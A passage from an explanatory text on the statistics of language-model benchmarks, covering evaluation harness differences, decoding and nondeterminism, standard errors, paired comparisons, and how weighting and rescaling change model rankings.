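If examples help the base model, the comparison understates the effect of tuning by the amount they help. Munjal and colleagues ran GSM8K in all four combinations for eight pairs of models, four of which are shown here. They used Pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is right.

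| Model | $B_0$ | $B_8$ | $T_0$ | $T_8$ | $T_0 - B_0$ | $T_8 - B_8$ | $T_0 - B_8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 | 73.9 | 61.9 | 81.3 | +5.2 | +7.4 | −12.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 93.0 | 67.9 | 96.1 | −29.7 | +3.1 | −25.0 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 95.4 | 58.2 | 91.5 | −32.7 | −3.9 | −37.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 97.9 | 67.6 | 95.8 | −31.2 | −2.1 | −30.3 |

Llama3-3B is the clearest case. Tuning raised its score by 5 points without examples in the prompt and by 7 with them, but comparing the tuned model without examples to the base model with them shows a loss of 12. Comparing the tuned model with examples to the base model without them would show a gain of almost 25.

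The larger models' zero-shot losses of about 30 points need a different explanation. Tuning is unlikely to have removed a third of their ability to do school arithmetic, since eight examples in the prompt bring nearly all of it back. Without examples, the tuned Llama3-70B also scored below the tuned Llama3-3B, which suggests that the form of the answers caused the losses. In this experiment, the tuned models had to reply in a structured data format, while a small auxiliary model extracted the answers from the base models' text.

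The 20 attempts also differed between the two kinds of model. For the base models, the software started each attempt from a different likely first token, which produces varied solutions. For the tuned models, it sampled at a temperature so low that the attempts must have been nearly identical. Munjal and colleagues leave it to future work to test both kinds of model with the same sampling. Until then, the table is good evidence that the number of examples matters, but not that base models are better at mathematics.

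Giving each model its preferred prompt makes sense for someone choosing which model to use, because they care about what each can do when prompted well, and a zero-shot score is a poor measure of that for a base model. But finding each model's best performance requires trying several prompts on both. To measure the effect of tuning, a paper has to hold the prompt fixed, and preferably report the base and tuned models under both prompts. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* argues that even a few-shot comparison is unfair, because the tuned model has seen far more examples of similar tasks in training. This objection matters more for measuring how well models learn from their prompts than for measuring what the extra training achieved.

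### How much the harness matters

In 2023, people using the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models run by the company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU there than in its own paper. As Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* recounts, three programs for running MMLU were in circulation. They used the same questions, and their prompts differed only in small ways, such as whether a line named the subject. They differed more in what they marked:

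- The original program, from the benchmark's makers, compared the probabilities of the four letters and ignored every other token.
- Stanford's HELM took whatever token the model found most probable, so a model that preferred some other word to all four letters got no credit.
- The harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the full answers, each with its letter and text.

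| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The original program and HELM give nearly the same scores, although the original ranks the answer letters by probability and HELM has the model generate a letter. The large differences come from marking full answers instead of letters, which lowered the strongest model's score by 15 points and raised the scores of two weak models, both at chance with letters, by seven or more. Falcon-40B scored about eight points below LLaMA-65B under the original program but about four points above it on the leaderboard. EleutherAI's volunteers then rewrote the harness to match the original, and Hugging Face recomputed the ranking.

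IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports gaps of up to 20 points between nominally identical evaluations. Berriche and colleagues found larger gaps in September 2026. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when the harness extracted its answer from generated text (generative scoring) and 86.6% when the harness compared the probabilities of the options (log-likelihood scoring). Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2% respectively. Qwen3.6 therefore leads by 40 points under generative scoring and trails by 27 under log-likelihood scoring.

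A likely reason for Qwen3.6's drop is that it normally reasons before answering, which it cannot do when it is scored by comparing option probabilities. Gemma-4's low generative score is probably partly due to the regular expression used to extract its answers. If RedSage-Bench were one of five benchmarks in a composite, changing only the scoring method would change the gap between these two models by more than 13 points.

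These are the extreme cases. Eight of the ten models changed score between the two methods, and the median change was 2.8 points. But when the team reran every benchmark with a standardised harness, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. On the 100 computer-security questions from MMLU, the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47, so models that had ranked high tended to rank low. Resampling the questions left the direction of the large moves almost unchanged, so luck in the choice of questions does not explain them. The audit covers only cybersecurity, and its standardised harness also involves choices, such as using a language model to judge answers.

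Prompt wording seems to matter less than it used to. Epoch AI found that four popular evaluation libraries each used a different prompt for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. It then ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, with high reasoning effort, under different prompts and sampling settings. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but they varied as much between runs with the same prompt and settings.

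Other parts of the protocol are now the main sources of variation. An open model can score differently depending on which company hosts it, because some hosts cut responses short or return errors. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, switching the agent software changed Kimi K2 Thinking's score by up to 15 points.

### Attempts at a common standard

Gu and colleagues proposed OLMES, a standard meant to settle these choices in advance. They started from a table of published scores on ARC-Challenge, in which Llama3-8B had 60.2% in one source and 78.6% in another, both with 25 examples. The lower score came from the cloze formulation and the higher one from answer letters. Llama2-13B was 0.8 points behind Llama3-8B in the first source, at 59.4%, and 11 points behind in the second.

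OLMES covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks for base models. For each benchmark, it fixes the exact prompt, the questions to use, the correction for answer length or prior probability, and five examples hand-picked so that the correct letters vary. OLMES scores each model in both the cloze and the lettered formulation and keeps the better result. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later family of open models, follows the standard for its multiple-choice tests.

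Keeping the better result means that two scores in the same column may come from different formulations. On ARC-Challenge, Falcon-7B's 49.7% is a cloze score and Llama2-13B's 67.3% is a lettered one. OLMES accepts this because a single formulation would either leave the weakest models at chance or score the strongest far below what they can do. Taking the better of two scores also slightly favours models whose two scores are close together and noisy. OLMES does not cover instruction-tuned models. It also leaves out generated answers and chain of thought, so it has no rule for extracting answers, the step where many of the largest errors in the cybersecurity audit arose.

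*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) defines a common format for recording evaluation protocols rather than prescribing one. A record states who ran the evaluation, on which model, with what settings and how to read the metric, and it can include the model's individual responses. Programs convert the output of HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect AI, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, into this format. By May 2026 the shared database held more than 200,000 results. It keeps conflicting results, including the two MMLU scores for LLaMA-65B.

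A format cannot recover details that nobody recorded. Averaged over the 31 data sources, the temperature setting and the maximum answer length each appear in 23% of records. Of all individual records, 98% omit the service or software that ran the model or mark it as unknown. The original publications often do not fill these gaps. Berriche and colleagues examined nine protocol choices in each of eight benchmarks, 72 in all, and could not reproduce 44 of them from the documentation alone.

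To test what could be learned from the format when the details are recorded, Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the results with the official ones, question by question. On one benchmark the two runs had no questions in common, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows and the same sampling procedure therefore picked different questions. On another, the official record contained empty responses from the model Pythia, all marked zero, while the rerun produced text that earned a few points. Smaller disagreements remained, and where a record lacked details of how the model had been run, the team could not always tell why two scores differed.

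## Greedy decoding, sampling and the error of an average

A model can get different scores in two runs that follow the same protocol. It may draw its answers at random, and even when it doesn't, rounding in the computation can change an answer. The benchmark is also only a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. For these reasons, a small gap between two averages may not reflect a real difference between the models.

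### One answer per question

Greedy decoding gives one answer to each question, so each question scores 0 or 1. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 60%. Sampling produces the right answer six times in ten, but greedy decoding picks it every time and scores 1. At 40%, greedy decoding would score 0.

This rounding doesn't generally cancel out over a whole benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's probability of being right is spread evenly between one third and 1. Sampled answers are right 67% of the time on average. Greedy decoding scores 75%, because it correctly answers every question on which that probability is above one half, and these make up three quarters of the test.

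Greedy decoding can also understate a model's accuracy when answers are longer. Suppose the most probable opening of a solution has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to a wrong answer, while six other openings have a probability of 0.1 each and always lead to the right one. Sampled solutions are then right 60% of the time, while greedy decoding always produces a wrong answer.

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, measured the difference for four instruction-tuned models. They ran each model once with greedy decoding and 50 times with sampling at a temperature of 0.7. Two of their benchmarks are new here: IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output, and MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning. Two of the models show what happens to an average:

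| Model | Decoding | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | IFEval | MuSR | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Greedy | 46.2 | 86.1 | 74.5 | 24.8 | 57.9 |
| | Mean of 50 samples | 46.1 | 85.6 | 71.1 | 29.0 | 58.0 |
| Ministral 8B | Greedy | 39.7 | 86.1 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 56.7 |
| | Mean of 50 samples | 36.3 | 84.9 | 49.8 | 50.8 | 55.5 |

Llama's average hardly changes, because it loses about as much on IFEval as it gains on MuSR. Ministral's average drops by 1.3 points, so its deficit grows from 1.2 points to 2.5. All four models scored lower on MuSR with greedy decoding, but none scored lower on the other three benchmarks.

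### Why greedy runs still differ

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that greedy decoding always produces the same text when the weights, prompt and numerical environment are all fixed. On a shared server, the numerical environment is rarely fixed. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

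*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable they can change which one is more probable, and the rest of the text then continues from a different token.

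The company sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. That software is slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

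Both birthplaces are correct, so a benchmark might well mark all 80 texts the same. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the batch size, or the number or version of the chips, can alter accuracy as well as the answers. Models that reason at length are the most affected, because an early rounding difference can change the rest of the chain of thought. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes the problem as common in practice.

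### Temperatures for reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, and their developers often advise against temperature 0. Qwen's documentation for Qwen3 recommends 0.6 in reasoning mode and warns that greedy decoding can cause worse performance and endless repetition. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends 1.0 for similar reasons. Under greedy decoding, a model that starts repeating itself may be unable to stop, and a long chain of thought gives it more chances to start.

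Greedy decoding is no longer available with some current models. The Amazon Web Services model card *Claude Fable 5.1* states that the temperature must be 1.0 or left unset.

Artificial Analysis now runs non-reasoning models at temperature 0 and reasoning models at 0.6, unless the developer recommends another value. Its index can therefore compare one model's score under greedy decoding with another's under sampling. This is reasonable for comparing models as people would use them, and a single temperature would put some models at a disadvantage. But part of the gap between two models may come from the difference in decoding.

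The default temperature depends on the harness. Among the four libraries that Epoch AI compared on GPQA-Diamond, EleutherAI's harness uses 0 for models it calls through an API, OpenAI's simple-evals and Groq's openbench use 0.5, and OpenAI's script for gpt-oss uses 1.0.

### Four numbers that papers call accuracy

When a model answers the same question several times, there is more than one way to score its answers. Suppose two models take a test of yes-or-no questions. Model A has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. Model B is always right on the same 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest.

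| What the paper reports | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy run | 100% | 70% |
| Mean over many sampled runs | 60% | 70% |
| Majority vote of five answers | 68.3% | 70% |
| Success in any of five tries | 99.0% | 70% |

For model A, the majority vote is right when at least three of the five answers are, which has a probability of

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.683$$

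Model A gets at least one of five tries right with probability $1 - 0.4^5 \approx 0.990$. Model B always gives the same answers, so its score never changes. Model A leads by 30 points under greedy decoding and trails by 10 on the mean. It also trails on a vote of five answers, but a vote of 25 would raise its score to about 85% and put it ahead.

The mean over repeats estimates how often a user who asks once will get a right answer. Artificial Analysis reports this mean when it pools repeated attempts. The majority vote measures the best answer a model can put forward when answers are easy to compare. Success in any of $k$ tries, often written pass@k, matters when a program can pick out the correct attempt, as with formal proofs or code that comes with tests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with such a checker, in which a model that is right 10% of the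 time on every question beats one that is always right on half of them and always wrong on the rest.

Without a checker, pass@k can be close to meaningless. Five coin flips will include the right answer to a yes-or-no question 97% of the time. The GSM8K scores above 90% that Munjal and colleagues report for several base models count a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeds, so they can't be compared with single-run accuracy.

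### The standard error of a score

A model's score depends partly on which questions happened to be on the test. The usual way to measure this, which Miller sets out for language models, is to treat the questions as independent random draws from a very large pool of possible questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on this sample and the score on the whole pool. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, with one answer each, it is

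$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score contains the pool's value in about 95% of cases. Yang and colleagues tested on 200 GSM8K problems, and their tuned Llama models scored around 57%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.57 \times 0.43 / 200} = 0.035$, or 3.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from 50% to 64%. With all 1,319 problems, the standard error would be 1.4 points.

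For a composite score with weights $w_k$, the standard errors of the tasks combine as

$$SE(C) = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2 \, SE_k^2}$$

This assumes that the errors on different benchmarks are independent as well. In a plain mean of five tasks, each weight is 1/5, so the GSM8K error alone would give the mean a standard error of 3.5/5 = 0.7 points. Here is the calculation for all five tasks, using the Llama scores for the rewritten training set:

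| Benchmark | Score | Questions used | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.6 | 14,079 | 0.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 47.2 | About 820 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 56.5 | 200 | 3.5 |
| BBH | 60.9 | 1,080 (27 × 40) | 1.5 |
| TyDiQA | 62.8 | 900 (9 × 100) | 1.6 |
| Mean of five | 57.4 | | 0.9 |

The TruthfulQA figure is approximate because the score is a product of two rates. The TyDiQA figure is an upper limit because answers can earn partial credit. The 200 GSM8K problems account for about 60% of the variance of the average. Running the other 1,119 problems would reduce the average's standard error from 0.9 to 0.6. Adding MMLU questions would barely reduce it.

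Including a small benchmark can make an average less precise than one of its parts. If a model scores 50% on both MMLU and HumanEval, which has 164 questions, its standard error is 0.4 points on MMLU, 3.9 on HumanEval and 2.0 on the mean of the two. Wang argues that such a plain average is probably worse than using MMLU alone. He proposes instead dividing the gap between two models on each benchmark by its standard error, checking whether the results agree, and then combining them. This makes a difference easier to detect, but even a precise MMLU score is weak evidence of programming ability, so a researcher who cares about code still has to include HumanEval.

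The independence assumption fails when questions come in groups. Several questions in a reading test may share a passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, are 250 problems in ten languages. When Miller allowed for such groups, the standard error rose from the usual 0.86 points to 1.62 on MGSM, and from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

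The 95% interval also relies on an approximation that needs a reasonably large sample. *Position* (2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In the extreme case, a model that answers all 40 questions on a test correctly gets a standard error of 0, even though it might get a 41st question wrong.

### Questions, decoding and training seeds

A sampled score has error from two sources, the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers. Zhang and colleagues separate them. Let $\mu$ be the model's average probability of being right, $\sigma^2$ the variance of that probability across questions, $n$ the number of questions and $k$ the number of answers per question. Then

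$$\text{Var} = \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}_{\text{choice of questions}} + \underbrace{\frac{\mu(1-\mu) - \sigma^2}{nk}}_{\text{decoding}}$$

Repeating each question more times shrinks only the second term, which comes from decoding. If a test has 200 questions and the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the standard error is 3.5 points with one answer per question, 2.5 with four, and at least 2.0 with any number. Greedy decoding removes the second term, but it turns every probability into 0 or 1, which in this example triples $\sigma^2$ and puts the standard error back at 3.5. Rerunning the test would give the same score, making it look exact. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

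Repeated answers also don't count as extra questions. Artificial Analysis runs CritPt, a 40-question physics test, five times. Treating the 200 answers as independent would give a standard error of 3.5 points at a score of 50%. The correct figure is 5.4 points if the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions.

Some gaps between runs are too large to be sampling noise. Zhang and colleagues report a gap of 18.6 points between the best and worst of Llama 3.1 8B's 50 runs on GSM8K. If the answers to its 1,319 questions were sampled independently, a single run's score would have a standard deviation of at most one point, and 50 runs would typically span four or five points. Something else probably went wrong in at least one run.

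A small benchmark cannot reliably detect small differences between scores. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss's average scores on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the settings, and that these differences were not statistically significant. At 77%, a single run on 198 questions has a standard error of 3.0 points, and the gap between two separate runs has a standard error of 4.2 points. A six-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors, below the 1.96 that researchers usually require. The evidence for a real difference is weaker still because 74% and 80% are the lowest and highest scores among several settings. Evaluators typically run this benchmark 8 to 32 times and average the results, which reduces the error from decoding but not the error from having only 198 questions.

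Random choices during training, such as the order of the examples, are a third source of error in comparisons of training methods. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Yang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-v0.3 on their full data set with two seeds and report an MMLU score of 52.6 ± 10.5. For two runs, a standard deviation of 10.5 means the scores were 14.8 points apart, at about 45 and 60. The standard error from the choice of MMLU questions is only 0.4. A likely explanation is that one of the two models gave its answers in the expected form less often, since a different seed is unlikely to remove that much knowledge.

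GSM8K shows the reverse. Both full-data Mistral models scored 43.5% (87 of the 200 problems), so the table lists ± 0.0. That is the spread between two training runs, but the score still has a standard error of 3.5 points from the choice of problems.

A seed can also affect several benchmarks at once, so the formula for the composite doesn't apply to this kind of error. The two Mistral runs on the rewritten training set differ by 9.0 points on TruthfulQA and by more than four on three other benchmarks. Their averages differ by only 0.9 because gains and losses cancelled, which could easily be luck with two runs. The rewritten set's lead over the full set, which no reweighting of the benchmarks could reverse, holds up reasonably well across runs. Both of its runs have a higher average than either full-set run, although the better full-set run has the highest MMLU score of the four. Most other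 rows in the table come from a single training run, so gaps of a few tenths of a point between them mean very little.

Published error bars often leave out one or more of these sources. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Which sources to include depends on the purpose. An error bar can leave out the variation from the choice of questions if only these particular questions matter, as with a list of famous open problems. It should include all three sources if the aim is to learn whether a training method works in general.

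### Comparing models on the same questions

Two models that take the same test face the same easy and hard questions, so luck in the choice of questions affects both in a similar way. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference between the models on each question:

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

The more often the two models succeed and fail on the same questions, the larger the covariance and the smaller the error of the gap. Only the questions on which they disagree matter. Suppose A solves 114 of 200 problems (57%) and B solves 124 (62%):

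| How the gap of 5 points is tested | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, using only the two scores | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Paired: 29 problems only B solves, 19 only A solves | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Paired: 14 problems only B solves, 4 only A solves | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The scores are the same in every row, but only the gap in the last row is significant at the usual threshold. The middle row is more typical, because Wang found across many pairs of models that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single model's marks. Pairing alone therefore cuts the standard error by about 30%. Much of the remaining error is decoding noise, which repeats can reduce. For two typical models on HumanEval, the smallest significant gap is 11 points unpaired and 8 points paired. With pairing and many repeats, it falls to between 2 and 4 points.

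With enough repeats, however, even a tiny gap becomes significant. In another of Wang's examples, one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another has a 61% chance. With enough samples, the test will show that the second is better, although both would score 100% by majority vote. The test does not measure whether a one-point gap matters.

Pairing also requires each model's result on every question, which most papers don't publish, and it doesn't account for variation between training seeds. For readers who have only the benchmark scores, Wang's rule of thumb is to use one model's standard error as the standard error of the gap. The two Llama models that changed places when TruthfulQA was left out are 0.6 points apart on average over five benchmarks, and the standard error of that average is about 0.9, not counting variation between training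 runs.

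## Weights, means and rescaling

Sampling error is one reason to distrust a small gap between two averages. Another is that the same answers can put either model ahead, depending on how the scores are weighted and scaled and which kind of mean combines them.

### Counting questions, tasks or categories

MMLU is a small task suite in itself, with 57 subjects of very different sizes. Let $s_j$ be a model's accuracy on subject $j$, $n_j$ the number of questions in that subject and $N$ the total number of questions. The two usual averages are

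$$\text{micro} = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}\, s_j \qquad\qquad \text{macro} = \frac{1}{57}\sum_j s_j$$

A macro average gives every subject a weight of 1.8%. A micro average gives a subject with 100 questions a weight of 0.7% and professional law, the largest subject, with about 1,500 questions, a weight of 11%. A model that scores 40% on law and 70% on everything else gets a micro average of 66.7% and a macro average of 69.5%.

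The micro average makes the best statistical use of the questions, because a macro average gives a score on 100 questions, which has a standard error of up to 5 points, the same weight as a score on 1,500. But MMLU probably has so many law questions because law exams were easy to find, which is a poor reason to give law 11% of the result.

BBH's 27 tasks are nearly equal in size, so their micro and macro averages barely differ, but some researchers count them as 23 tasks, which changes the macro average. In the data that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes, most BBH tasks have 250 questions, while logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects have 750 each, because each consists of three sub-tasks. Researchers who count 23 tasks give these two a combined weight of 2/23, or 9%. Researchers who count each sub-task separately give them 6/27,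 or 22%. A model that scores 40% on these two and 65% on the rest averages 62.8% over 23 tasks and 59.4% over 27.

A category average first takes the mean within each group of related benchmarks and then the mean of the groups. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes this method for comparing versions of Beam, an open-weight model. With $C$ the set of categories and $E_c$ the benchmarks in category $c$, the overall score is

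$$O = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \frac{1}{|E_c|}\sum_{e \in E_c} z_e$$

where $z_e$ is the rescaled score on benchmark $e$. This stops a developer who adds five more coding tests from turning the average into a coding score. But someone has to draw the categories. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of the rewritten and full training sets for Llama, two reasonable groupings of the five benchmarks give opposite results (positive gaps favour the rewritten set):

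| Categories | Category gaps | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU, TruthfulQA), reasoning (GSM8K, BBH), reading (TyDiQA) | +2.0, −1.3, +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K), language (TruthfulQA, BBH, TyDiQA) | −2.5, −4.3, +3.2 | −1.2 |

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) suggests instead weighting each type of task by how often it comes up when people use the model. This gives the weights a meaning, but they then differ between groups of users, and few papers have the data to estimate them.

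### Uneven subject areas inside a benchmark

MMLU comes with subject labels, so a reader can calculate both averages. Many benchmarks have no labels, and a single area may dominate them without anyone noticing. HARMONY, the measure behind the filtering experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, is meant to detect this. It uses the same groups of similar questions. If group $i$ contains a share $w_i$ of the questions, the model's accuracy on it is $s_i$, and its accuracy on the whole benchmark is $\mu$, then with $k$ groups

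$$K_i = e^{-\left(\frac{s_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2} \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i K_i}{\sum_j w_j K_j} \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

$K_i$ is close to 1 when the group's accuracy is near the overall accuracy and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. $H$ is the entropy of the resulting shares, which measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. $H$ is 1 when all the groups are the same size and the model does equally well on each.

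The 19 benchmarks differed widely in HARMONY, and those with low values were also less consistent from model to model. In two OLMo 2 models, HARMONY dipped early in pretraining and then rose steadily, although overall accuracy changed only slightly.

A single value of $H$ is hard to interpret. Suppose a benchmark has four groups, one with 85% of the questions and three with 5% each, and a model scores 60% on every group. The average describes each group perfectly, yet $H$ is only 0.42 because the groups are unequal in size. If the four groups are equal in size and the accuracies are 90, 70, 50 and 30%, the average of 60% describes none of them well, but $H$ is 0.93. It is also 0.93 when the accuracies are 66, 62, 58 and 54%, because the formula sets the width $b$ from the spread of the accuracies. HARMONY therefore measures the shape of the distribution and not how far apart the groups are,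 as Uzunoğlu and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend reporting it beside accuracy, as a complement to the scores for each group, which are more informative.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) averages accuracy across benchmarks and describes this as giving each one equal importance. Benchmarks with a wider spread of scores still have more influence on the ranking. One on which scores run from 6 to 90 can decide the order, while one on which every model scores about 54 has little effect because it adds about the same amount to every average.

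The variance of the composite scores across models measures this influence. For a composite $C = \sum_k w_k S_k$, where $S_k$ is the score on benchmark $k$, the variance splits exactly into one term per benchmark:

$$\operatorname{Var}(C) = \sum_k w_k \operatorname{Cov}(S_k, C) \qquad\qquad \text{share}_k = \frac{w_k \operatorname{Cov}(S_k, C)}{\operatorname{Var}(C)}$$

The shares add up to 1, though a share can be negative if a benchmark tends to favour the models that do badly overall.

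Here is the calculation for four models and three tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Kazemi and colleagues' harder successor to BBH. The tasks are judging causes, counting objects in a long list and picking the funniest caption for a *New Yorker* cartoon.

| Model | Causes | Counting | Captions | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 54.0 | 90.0 | 16.0 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54.5 | 76.5 | 20.0 | 50.3 |
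| GPT-4o | 54.0 | 6.5 | 23.0 | 27.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 24.7 |
| Weight | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | |
| Share of variance | 1.7% | 96.3% | 1.9% | |

The three tasks have equal weight, but counting accounts for 96% of the differences between the models' averages. GPT-4o is the best of the four models at captions, but its average is 25 points below o3-mini's.

Tasks with a wide spread of scores have more influence on how models rank by average score, and this is partly appropriate. If four models are equally good at judging causes, a task that tests this gives no reason to prefer one of them. But a wide spread can also come from the protocol, as when a base model or a badly tuned one fails to give its answers in the expected form. A few such failures then affect the average more than real differences on other tasks.

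Correlation matters as well as spread. $\operatorname{Cov}(S_k, C)$ includes the covariance of benchmark $k$ with every other benchmark in the suite, so two benchmarks that measure nearly the same thing increase each other's influence on the average. In a composite of six benchmarks for 4,576 models, *BenchScope* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between BBH and MMLU-Pro, so an equal-weight average counts roughly the same information twice. Leaving out MMLU-Pro kept the overall ranking much the same (a Kendall's τ of 0.946), but the leading model, which ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark MATH, dropped to fourth, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

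### Rescaling is another way of choosing weights

The usual remedy for unequal scales is to rescale each benchmark before averaging. The common methods all subtract one number and divide by another:

$$R_k = \frac{S_k - a_k}{b_k}$$

When two models A and B go through the same rescaling, $a_k$ cancels out of the comparison:

$$\sum_k w_k \big[R_k(A) - R_k(B)\big] = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{b_k}\big[S_k(A) - S_k(B)\big]$$

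A rescaled average therefore ranks models in the same order as a weighted average of the raw scores with weights $w_k/b_k$. Choosing a rescaling means choosing weights, although papers seldom present it that way.

| Rescaling | Subtracts ($a_k$) | Divides by ($b_k$) | The scale changes when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Score from guessing, $g$ | $1 - g$ | The number of answer options changes |
| Min-max | Lowest score in the comparison | Highest minus lowest | The best or worst model changes |
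| z-score | Mean score in the comparison | Standard deviation | Any model joins or leaves |
| Two references | Lower reference score | Upper minus lower | Someone replaces a reference |

**Chance rescaling.** Suppose a model knows a fraction $q$ of the answers and guesses the rest at random. Its accuracy is $q + (1-q)g$, and rescaling recovers $q$ exactly:

$$\frac{S - g}{1 - g} = q$$

Correcting for chance turns an accuracy of 55% on four-choice questions into $(0.55 - 0.25)/0.75 = 0.40$, and 70% on two-choice questions into $(0.70 - 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40$. If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, both scores mean that it knows the answers to 40% of the questions. Of the four methods, only this one has a scale that depends on the benchmark alone, so adding or removing models does not affect it.

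Rescaling scores for chance changes the weights in the average. One raw point on a two-choice test becomes two points, while a point on a test without answer options remains one point. Suppose model A scores 80% on a two-choice test and 50% on a test without options, and model B scores 70% and 62%. B leads 66 to 65 on the raw average, but A leads 55 to 51 after rescaling. Rescaling also doubles the standard error of the two-choice score.

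The guessing model is also only an approximation. A language model that rules out two of four options and guesses between the rest scores about 50% without knowing any answer. The value of $g$ can be wrong too. *Quantifying construct validity* lists seven answer options for BBH's logical deduction, but the task pools questions about three, five and seven objects. Using seven options for all of them gives a chance level of 14%, when the average over the three sub-tasks is 23%.

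**Min-max rescaling** gives the best model in the comparison a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data-science competitions, uses it because the competitions have incompatible metrics, and for some of them lower is better. Nissim, Croce and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian*, used it for the same reason in CALAMITA, a collection of Italian-language tasks built by more than 80 contributors. They warn that a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison.

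The four models are two sizes of Llama 3.1; ANITA-8B, a Llama model tuned on Italian requests; and Minerva-7B, a model pretrained from scratch on a corpus that is half Italian. In one CALAMITA task, a model picks the meaning of a word in context, and in another it translates into Italian. The translation metric, ChrF, measures how much the character sequences in the model's translation overlap with those in a reference translation.

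| Model | Word meaning | Translation | Min-max mean, all four models | Min-max mean, without Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9 | 67.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3 | 62.4 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| ANITA-8B | 51.2 | 59.1 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Minerva-7B | 21.5 | 63.4 | 0.25 | |

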